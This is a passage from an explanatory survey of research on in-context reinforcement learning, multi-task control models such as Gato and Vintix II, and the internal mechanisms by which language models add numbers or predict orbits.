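The formula also suggests that the teacher doesn't have to be learning. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, replaced the training histories with records of a teacher that was given the goal from the start and did no learning. Its actions were all random at first, and the random share then fell gradually. A transformer trained on these records learned to find new goals by trial and error.

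In a second experiment, the demonstrator kept acting randomly part of the time, so that even its best episodes earned only 40 to 50 percent of the possible return. The transformer did much better on unseen goals:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Transformer after in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Water maze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

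Posterior sampling does not explain these gains, because a model that matched the data exactly would also copy the demonstrator's remaining random actions. The transformer must have either continued the trend of improvement beyond the data or filtered out some of those random actions, so a transformer that improves in context has not necessarily copied a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A new algorithm or recognition of familiar tasks

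If the model only infers which training task it has been given, "learning" may overstate what it does. In Dark Room, for example, it might store a list of possible goals and check them one by one.

Lee and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is about familiar tasks. It limits regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, regret grows at most in proportion to

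C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

apart from logarithmic factors. Because of the square root, the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in training. If a test task never occurred in training, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

The experimental results go beyond this guarantee. DPT was trained on 80 goals in Dark Room, and it also found goals in the other 20 cells and returned to them. A model limited to the 80 training goals would have had no basis for predicting a reward in those cells. Like the regression models trained on enough different functions, DPT had learned a rule that also works on tasks outside its training set.

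The number of training tasks also mattered. Laskin and colleagues trained separate models on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks and tested them all on the same new tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat but still performed poorly, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 performed best. All the tasks took place in the same kind of room, so even the best models may have relied heavily on what the tasks have in common.

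Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied how such a model works internally. They trained a three-layer transformer with the DPT method on 5 × 5 grids and, separately, on branching mazes. Every environment had its own random code for each location, so the model could not recognize places from training. In a new grid, it came close to the maximum return once its records contained a single reward. In more than 60 percent of tests, it took a shortcut instead of the roundabout path in its records, often through cells it had never visited.

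Fang and Rajan found neither of the two main textbook methods for solving such tasks, which are learning the value of each state and planning a path using a model of the environment. In the branching mazes, probes could recover reliable values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the whole route. The model still chose correctly when the researchers prevented the current position from attending to records of the places between it and the goal. A path planner would need those records at that point.

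The evidence suggests that the model uses a different method in each kind of environment. In the grids, it works out the coordinates of each location from the recorded moves, computes the direction from the current cell to the goal, and steps that way. In the mazes, it marks the recorded moves that lie on the path between the root and the reward. If the current location is on that path, it uses the marked moves to choose a branch, and otherwise it goes back toward the root. This works because going back is the best move at all but 6 of the 127 locations. The model computes much of this in advance and stores the results alongside the recorded steps.

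These procedures work with new goals and new observations, so the model does more than recognize familiar tasks. But each depends on the layout that its training tasks shared. Heading straight for the goal would probably fail in a grid with internal walls, where Q-learning would still work given enough experience. Training on a wider range of tasks has only partly solved this problem so far. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vintix II* that scaled-up versions of Algorithm Distillation generalized poorly to unseen tasks, though their own scaled-up DPT did better.

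### Which algorithms a transformer can run

Lin and colleagues proved that transformers can closely approximate three standard reinforcement learning algorithms from the history in their input. The first is LinUCB, for bandits in which each action is a list of features a and its expected reward is w·a. It estimates w by ridge regression and chooses the action with the highest value of

ŵ·a + α √(aᵀ(λI + Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ)⁻¹ a)

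The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus that is large when the features of action a differ from those of the actions aⱼ already tried. The other two algorithms are Thompson sampling for the same bandits and UCB-VI, which combines dynamic programming with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

For a bandit with T rounds, the first two designs need a number of layers that grows roughly as √T to solve the ridge regression with an accelerated form of gradient descent. UCB-VI needs 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, because the value estimates are computed backward from the end of the episode. That would be 48 layers for the 20-step episodes in Dark Room. Laskin and colleagues' transformer had four, so these designs are a poor guide to how trained models work.

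Lin and colleagues also give a learnability result. If some transformer of the given size can imitate the teacher, and training finds the weights that best fit the data, the gap in reward between the trained transformer and the teacher shrinks as the number of training histories grows. Like earlier results of this kind, it does not establish that gradient descent finds those weights. In small simulations, an eight-layer transformer trained on LinUCB's histories did nearly as well as LinUCB, and one trained on best actions closely matched Thompson sampling. UCB did better than both in the second case, which fits the theory that the model imitates Thompson sampling even when a better method exists.

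### Temporal-difference learning in the layers

For one part of reinforcement learning, there is direct evidence that training finds a known algorithm. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of states under a fixed policy. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing each estimate with the reward plus the estimate for the next state. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and its estimated value is w·φ(s), one update over n recorded steps is

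w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ [rⱼ + γ w·φ(sⱼ′) − w·φ(sⱼ)] φ(sⱼ)

where sⱼ′ is the next state, α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards. The formula resembles the gradient step for regression, except that rⱼ + γ w·φ(sⱼ′) replaces the known output yⱼ. The target therefore changes as the estimates improve.

Wang and colleagues proved that one attention layer without softmax can perform one such update. Suppose an agent walks from a far cell to a near cell and then to an exit, where it earns 1 point. With γ = 0.9, and with the step size set so that each update moves an estimate all the way to its target, the values spread backward one cell per layer:

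| | Far cell | Near cell |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated environments. They trained it only to give good value estimates and left every weight free to change. The final weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the designed ones, as they had for a single layer trained on regression.

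The TD procedure appeared only when both the environment's dynamics and the features of the states varied during training. The researchers also proved that once training a one-layer transformer reaches a certain family of weights, which includes weights that perform TD learning, it cannot leave that family. They did not prove that training reaches it.

In a later paper from the same university, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) proved that a single layer can use chain of thought to repeat the TD update, writing out each new estimate of w and reading it back. The error shrinks by a constant factor with each written step until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the input. They also proved that the required weights minimize the training loss. Both papers concern estimating values, which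 is only part of choosing good actions, and their main proofs assume attention without softmax.

### Histories longer than the input

Algorithm Distillation needs several episodes in its input, but the computation required for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Ma and colleagues' recurrent version, published in September 2026, keeps recent steps in full and compresses older ones. When the space for recent steps is full, a second transformer combines them with the existing summary into a new summary of fixed size. A learned gate controls how much of the old summary is kept.

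To test this memory, the researchers interrupted a bandit task. The agent pulled arms 50 times, took a series of random actions that earned no reward, and then pulled arms another 50 times. The researchers trained all the models on UCB histories with a 50-step interruption.

| Model | 50-step interruption (as in training) | 100 or 200 steps (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, short input | Forgot the first 50 pulls and explored again | Forgot and explored again |
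| Algorithm Distillation, long input | Used the earlier pulls | Much worse |
| Recurrent version | Used the earlier pulls, with lower regret | Matched UCB |

The long-input model could take in an entire 150-step training history. The new interruptions lengthened the histories to 200 and 300 steps without changing the bandit or adding useful information. They would not change UCB's choices, so the model's failure on the longer histories means it had not fully learned the algorithm it appeared to copy. The addition and sorting models failed similarly on longer inputs.

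The recurrent version also used less computation per action than the long-input model, 16 percent as much in the bandit task and 7 percent as much on simulated robot arms. It scored higher than ordinary Algorithm Distillation in Dark Key-to-Door, but DPT, which had trained on optimal actions, did better than both. Ma and colleagues attribute DPT's advantage to the weak source algorithm, whose histories limited what either version of Algorithm Distillation could learn. The recurrent version's main drawback is that its training is less stable, because the gradient has to pass back through a series of memory updates.

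## One model trained on many control tasks

Most of the agents described so far learned a single game, robot or family of grid rooms. Language models can be used for many tasks in large part because each is a large network trained on very broad data. Such a model is called a foundation model. Since 2022, researchers have tried this approach in control, training one model on dozens or hundreds of tasks at once.

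A network that performs hundreds of tasks it was trained on may have stored a separate policy for each. Tests on new tasks are more informative, and it matters whether the model learns them through further training, from an expert's demonstrations, or from only its own attempts.

### Forty-one Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained one Decision Transformer with 200 million weights on 41 Atari games. The data covered 4.1 billion steps from Q-learning agents at every stage of their training.

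A good target return in one game may be impossible in another, so the model learned to predict the return as well as the action. To play well, the system drew a return at each step after shifting the predicted distribution toward high values. It gave each return R a score of

log P(R) + 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

If the bounds are −20 and 100, the range of returns in the paper, every extra 12 points multiplies the chance of drawing a return by about 2.7. If the model considers a return of 80 one-tenth as likely as a return of 20, the return of 80 becomes about 15 times as likely to be drawn, but a practically impossible return stays unlikely. Chen and colleagues had favored short paths in their graph experiment in a similar way. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) found that the approach still relied heavily on human expertise.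 Tatematsu and Wachi improved scores on many games by setting each game's target from the recorded data, without further training.

The model reached 126 percent of human level, compared with 101 percent for its training data. Both figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. Agents trained on a single game still did better. Scores rose as the model grew from 10 to 200 million weights, while conservative Q-learning did not benefit from larger networks. Each result comes from a single training run.

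In this experiment, a model with 40 million weights did better when it trained on all the data than on only the best 10 percent. It also beat filtered cloning, which imitated only that 10 percent. As in the original Atari results, the weaker episodes were useful.

The model's input held only four frames of a game, far too few for it to learn from earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues adapted the model to five new games by fine-tuning it on 1 percent of the recorded play from each. It learned the new games better than networks with other kinds of pretraining, so training on the 41 games had helped. The researchers left open whether such a model could adapt without fine-tuning, and cautioned that Atari games all share the same format for images and actions.

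### Gato and RoboCat

DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, covered a wider range of tasks. A single network with about 1.2 billion weights was trained on 604 tasks and could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of the tasks. According to Lee and colleagues, almost all of its control data were near-optimal, and it needed an expert's trajectory as a prompt. Polubarov and colleagues point out that systems of this type typically don't use rewards to correct their behavior as they act.

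According to the article *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, it is not very impressive that Gato, one giant network, could do the work of 600 small ones, but its transfer to new tasks is more interesting. Gato's developers fine-tuned it on four new tasks, and on three of them Gato outperformed models trained specifically for the task.

*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms. Its developers trained the model on 240 tasks and fine-tuned it on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task. After fine-tuning, the model could also generate its own data on a new task for the next round of training, which let it improve from its own attempts, but only through changes to its weights.

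### An agent that learns between attempts

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), learned by trial and error instead of from a fixed set of records. It trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, which differ in their goals, objects, layouts and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The game can hide such a rule, so the player has to discover it.

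During training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use information from a failed attempt to earn more reward on the next. Reinforcement learning favored weights that did this.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training system therefore filtered out unsuitable tasks by comparing the agent's score on each new task with that of a policy that did nothing. Another method repeated the tasks where the agent's last attempt seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible.

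The agent solved new tasks within minutes with its weights fixed, about as quickly as people who had practiced in the same world. It could explore, find a solution and then refine it. Of the memory designs tested, a transformer worked best, and an ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks.

This is in-context reinforcement learning over a far larger range of tasks than in Dark Room. But the agent always had the same kind of body, controls and rules, so the result does not extend to Atari games or real robot arms. The method also needs a simulator that can produce huge numbers of tasks. For its first four billion steps, the agent also had help from learning to match a smaller agent that had trained in the same way.

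### Vintix II

Vintix II, which Polubarov and colleagues released in April 2026, learns from rewards in its input across many unrelated domains. It has 928 million weights and was trained on about 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings.

The model was trained with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer method. For each task, a competent controller, called the demonstrator, supplied the action labels. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions to record both good and bad behavior. The model's input contains up to about 4,000 of these recorded steps in shuffled order.

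Actions such as steering angles are continuous, which creates a problem. If a car can pass an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, a model that predicts the average will steer straight into it. Vintix II uses flow matching instead. In training, it takes a random starting value x₀ and the correct action a*, and picks a point between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a*, where t is between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict the direction a* − x₀ from this point. To act, it starts from a new random value and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Some starting values lead to −1 and others to +1, so the car commits to one side.

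Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on 46 tasks that it had not trained on. A score of 0 percent matches random actions, and 100 percent matches the demonstrator. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in the input, the model averaged 102 percent in driving (MetaDrive), 78 percent in managing building energy (CityLearn), 92 percent in heating and cooling (SinerGym) and 100 percent in controlling physical systems (ControlGym). The model can imitate these demonstrations, so it does not have to explore.

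In a separate test, the model started with an empty input and could learn only from its own attempts. The table gives the lowest and highest task scores in each domain, in percent. The test with changed walking robots is additional to the 46 tasks.

| Domain | What was new | With demonstrations | Starting empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 4 road layouts | 70 to 110 | 90 to 100 |
| CityLearn | 4 later months of the simulated year | 80 | 80 |
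| SinerGym | 11 periods of mixed weather, after hot and cool weather in training | 70 to 120 | −10 to 120 |
| ControlGym | 3 related physical systems | 100 | −450 to 100 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | 5 higher values of one setting | 80 to 100 | 100 |
| MuJoCo walking robots and others | Changed gravity and viscosity | 60 to 100 | 80 to 100 |
| Meta-World robot arm | 5 tasks, such as locking a door | 0 to 100 | 0 to 60 |
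| Bi-DexHands, two robot hands | 4 tasks, such as opening a door outward | −120 to 30 | −130 to 30 |
| Kinetix, 2D physics puzzles | 6 tasks | −10 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| HumEnv humanoid | 3 tasks, such as a T-pose | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |

### Changed conditions and new tasks

Most of the strong results are on variants of training tasks. A controller that ignores its recent experience may still cope with 10 percent more gravity or drive on a new arrangement of familiar road segments, so a high score on such a variant is weak evidence that the model learned anything from its input. A high score on a new task would be stronger evidence, because the old behavior is more likely to fail there.

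Vintix II did much better in the first five domains in the table, where nearly all of the 27 held-out tasks are variants, than in the last four. It reached at least 75 percent of the demonstrator's level on 25 of those 27 tasks with demonstrations and on 22 without. On the 19 held-out tasks in the last four domains, it reached that level on four with demonstrations and on only one without. That one was a difficult arm task in Kinetix, and the training set included three other arm tasks from the same collection.

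The count of 19 includes a task in which one robot hand passes an object to the other. The model could not attempt this task because it has separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions, and no training task had this format. Polubarov and colleagues scored the task as 0. For the same reason, the model cannot move to an entirely new domain.

They report that starting without demonstrations worked about as well as starting with them in eight of the ten domains. In Kinetix and HumEnv, however, the results are similar because the model did poorly both ways. The domain averages are also interquartile means, which can partly hide a failure on one task. On a quantum-physics equation in ControlGym, the model matched the demonstrator when it had demonstrations but did far worse than random actions without them.

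The Meta-World results are the clearest sign that the model could carry out some tasks when given demonstrations but often failed to discover what to do on its own. On three of the five new tasks, it scored at least 90 percent with demonstrations but 60, 20 and 10 percent without them. On the 45 training tasks, where only the goal positions were new, it matched the demonstrator on all 45 with demonstrations but stayed near zero on five without them. Polubarov and colleagues also conclude that exploration remains limited, though they cite earlier arguments that it is unrealistic to expect adaptation to Meta-World's new tasks without extra information.

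Vintix II still improved on the original Vintix, a 2025 model that used Algorithm Distillation. With demonstrations, its scores on unseen tasks were 63 percent higher in Meta-World, 17 percent higher in Bi-DexHands and 4 percent higher in MuJoCo. But it also had more than three times as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Even more data might help, because Vintix II trained on less than one recorded step per weight, while researchers recommend about 20 tokens per weight for language models.

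### Training language models across episodes

A language model already has broad knowledge from text, and it can reason in words between actions. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach such a model to learn from its own attempts. Their method, ORBIT, gives the model three episodes of the same task and keeps the full record in its input. In Mastermind, for example, the secret code stays the same, so a wrong guess in the first episode is useful in the next two.

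For each task, the model produces four records of three episodes each. A record's reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds, and training reinforces records with more successes than average. If the four records contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so training makes the actions in the last record more likely and those in the first less likely.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They tested the models on Mastermind and on mazes where the player can see only the neighboring cells. As a control, they trained a model on the same five games but rewarded success in single episodes. The table gives success rates in the third episode for the version with 8 billion weights.

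| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3 model | 22% | 27% |
| Single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Three linked episodes (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose from episode to episode in both games, while the control's leveled off or fell. A version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model, at high reasoning effort on the average of the two games. Increasing ORBIT's size improved results most in the third episode and little in the first, as expected if larger models made better use of their experience. That comparison used each model's best checkpoint on the third episode, which makes the results look somewhat better.

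The gain in exploration is less clear. After failing a maze once, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new cells in the second episode, compared with 4.1 for the control and 4.7 for ORBIT, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase. ORBIT's larger advantage in Mastermind suggests that it mainly learned to use what earlier episodes revealed.

The test games weren't included in this training, but the language model's earlier training probably covered them, since explanations of Mastermind and mazes are common in text. Wordle also gives feedback similar to Mastermind's, marking symbols that are correct but in the wrong place. Still, the control had the same advantages and did much worse in Mastermind. The models' 32,000-token input limited the experiment to three episodes, so it doesn't test learning over long periods.

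### Which environments to train on

In June 2026, Zighem and Vie argued in *Position: Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* that reinforcement learning still lacks a true foundation model because researchers have neglected the choice of training environments. Language models can train on text from the internet. Models that make predictions from tables of data have no comparable source, so researchers train them on artificial tables generated by a carefully designed random process. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually train models on a few existing families of tasks, and the models end up suited to those families. Zighem and Vie want a process that generates environments with little computation, covers the range of intended uses and has enough structure to be worth learning.

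They also propose replacing the growing record of episodes with a summary of fixed size. For every state and action, the summary holds the number of times the agent tried that action, the average reward and how often each state came next. A 5 × 5 grid with four actions has 100 state-action pairs with 27 numbers each, or 2,700 in total, however many episodes the agent has played. This works only if the agent can observe the full state and there are few enough states to list.

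To demonstrate the idea, they generated random environments with up to a few dozen states, computed the best policy for each by dynamic programming, and trained a graph neural network to predict that policy from a summary of limited exploration. They then compared the network with Q-learning and UCB-VI on standard test environments. In one of these, FrozenLake, the agent moves on a grid with holes and sometimes slips. The table gives the median number of episodes each method needed to settle on a solution.

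| Environment | Trained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The network has an advantage because its training included many random grids, while the other two methods start with no information about typical environments. Zighem and Vie expect transfer from about 50 states to 500 to be difficult, since larger graphs also differ in structure.

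The results from Vintix II support their argument. Its ten domains come from existing benchmarks, and it does well mainly on tasks close to those it trained on. The Adaptive Agent is a partial counterexample, because its designers built an enormous space of tasks and had the training system select the useful ones. But that space covers a single simulated world, and nobody has shown that training in it prepares an agent for other kinds of control.

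ORBIT suggests that pretraining on text could make up for some of the missing variety, since training on five games was enough to improve learning in two others. Text may help less with tasks such as controlling two robot hands, which depend on precise movements that are hard to describe in words. Training on more varied environments also has a drawback, because an agent that has to allow for a wider range of environments must find out more by trial and error. It can solve a grid in six episodes only if it already expects certain kinds of layout.

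## Algorithms inside pretrained language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a task, generated data for it and often marked the digits or steps that mattered. Language models are instead trained only to predict the next token of text, where sums appear in price lists, dates and homework. They can still answer 36 + 59 correctly in one forward pass. Between 2024 and 2025, three groups of researchers studied how models do this, and each group described it differently.

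Many language models represent a number such as 36 as a single token. Meta's Llama 3 does this for whole numbers up to about 1,000. The model therefore receives no separate digits to line up in columns. It has to learn from text that 36 ends in 6, just as the modular addition networks had to learn from equations that 12 comes after 11.

### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with public weights: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To find the parts that do arithmetic, they replaced a single component's output on one problem with its output on another, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions.

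In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward networks in the middle and late layers compute the answer. These components accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on the four basic operations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to preserve most of that performance.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to such patterns and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

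They tested this by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Removing the neurons whose patterns fit a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

The model's mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant heuristics, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than those it got right. But those neurons gave the right answer a weaker total boost. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced another mechanism. By contrast, the networks that grokked modular addition memorized first and switched to a general method later.

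### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the vectors that represent numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They found that a model's vector for a number a closely fits a combination of nine quantities:

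a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the numbers along a line, and each value of T places them around a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle gives a helix. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles, as in the Clock procedure for modular addition. For 36 + 59:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
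|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Last digit is 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

As in modular addition, several circles work better than one, because 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's vector with the helix formula's approximation of the original number's vector. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original number's actual vector and 3.1 for a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms. Deleting the helix from the vector hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole vector.

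In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock. The helix of the sum explained less of the behavior of Llama 3.1-8B than of the other two models.

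### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's researchers studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. They trained a second network to imitate its feedforward layers using features, which are components that each respond to a recognizable kind of input. They could then trace which features influenced an answer. For 36 + 59, the features formed two parallel paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
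- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate an entry in a memorized addition table, which gives a last digit of 5.

95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so the model does not need to carry a 1.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. One example was a citation of a journal's volume 36, which the journal's founding date places in 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the same piece of arithmetic in very different contexts.

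When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, but the researchers found no such steps in the forward pass. Their own account is incomplete because the second network only approximates the model and does not explain how attention selects the numbers to combine.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

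In all of these accounts, the model combines approximate information about size with exact information about remainders. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the same information as the circle with T = 2, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 carries information about size. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with their four periods, plus a linear part. These fitted inputs gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real ones.

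*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly found that models use low-frequency waves for the size of the answer and high-frequency waves for properties such as whether it is odd or even. But it attributed the remainders mainly to attention layers, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama found that feedforward layers do most of the computation. The choice of model may explain part of this difference, since the paper's main analysis used a fine-tuned GPT-2.

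Researchers disagree over whether the parts form a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence in which the model builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules whose effects add up, and conclude that the models use no robust algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. Until someone isolates the step that combines the parts, the evidence fits either description. Anthropic's researchers also found features that waves do not describe well, such as one for answers that begin with 95.

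None of these mechanisms is an algorithm for adding numbers of any length. All three groups studied small numbers, and the first two used only numbers that fit in one token. In GPT-J, the main component of the number vectors jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents even three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

### Combining learned parts

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same table entry in sums and citations, which raises the question of how easily transformers combine skills they already have. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama-architecture models from scratch on several simple tasks and on a task that combined them.

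In one combined task, the model starts at a word in a list and jumps to the word whose first two characters match the last two of the current one. It has to write down the right-hand neighbor of each word it reaches. Simpler tasks covered matching words and finding neighbors separately. The model learned all of the tasks, but it needed about a million examples of the combined one, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks together. Training on the simpler tasks did not significantly reduce the number of examples it needed for the combined task.

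A search program that had the simpler operations as building blocks learned the combined task from a single example. The difficulty therefore lay in how gradient descent uses earlier learning. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on broad text, also failed at these tasks when given a description and a few worked examples. These were 2024 models, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

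### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Addition has a known answer that researchers can look for inside a model. A broader hope is that a model trained to predict data will discover the laws that produced them. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

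Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting a star. It predicted new orbits very accurately. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

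They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. When a learner has only a few examples, its assumptions determine how it fills the gaps. The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a description of the state that should matter. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create 100 small datasets in which the output depends only on that state, in a different way each time.
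3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They check whether the copies make similar predictions for inputs with similar states, and compare them with a simple model that receives the true state.

The orbit model did poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. Given the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of these predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method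 that looked up the two most similar known states, the program found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that had the right state.

A similar gap appeared in Othello, a board game. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but its training did not improve its results on the probe. A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the underlying state. When fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces, the Othello model was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the same network without the earlier training.

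### Objections to the orbit experiment

One objection is that the orbits alone do not determine the force. In the main simulations, a planet's path depends on the mass of its star but not on its own mass, while the force depends on both. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, but it did no better.

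The training objective also did not favor learning forces. An ellipse predicts a single planet's path well, so fitting one is a legitimate solution to the task, though it does not transfer to problems about force. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether models had so far made the step from orbits to forces, not whether they could.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from the way Vafa and colleagues set up the model. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Neighboring bins started with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn from data which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, the best straight-line fit to these vectors explained only 86 percent of the variation in position.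 A circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters, and without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or forces.

They therefore gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up from one prediction to the next. With these changes, it predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did.

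The model developed representations of Newton's forces only after a third change, which limited its input to the most recent positions. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − Δt² · GM · rₜ/|rₜ|³

where rₜ is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A model with only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it needs something like the last term.

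This shows that a transformer can learn forces from orbits, but the designers gave it an important hint by removing the older positions, much as the designers of the addition experiments labeled matching digits. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces in the model's internal vectors, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could use forces in a new task.

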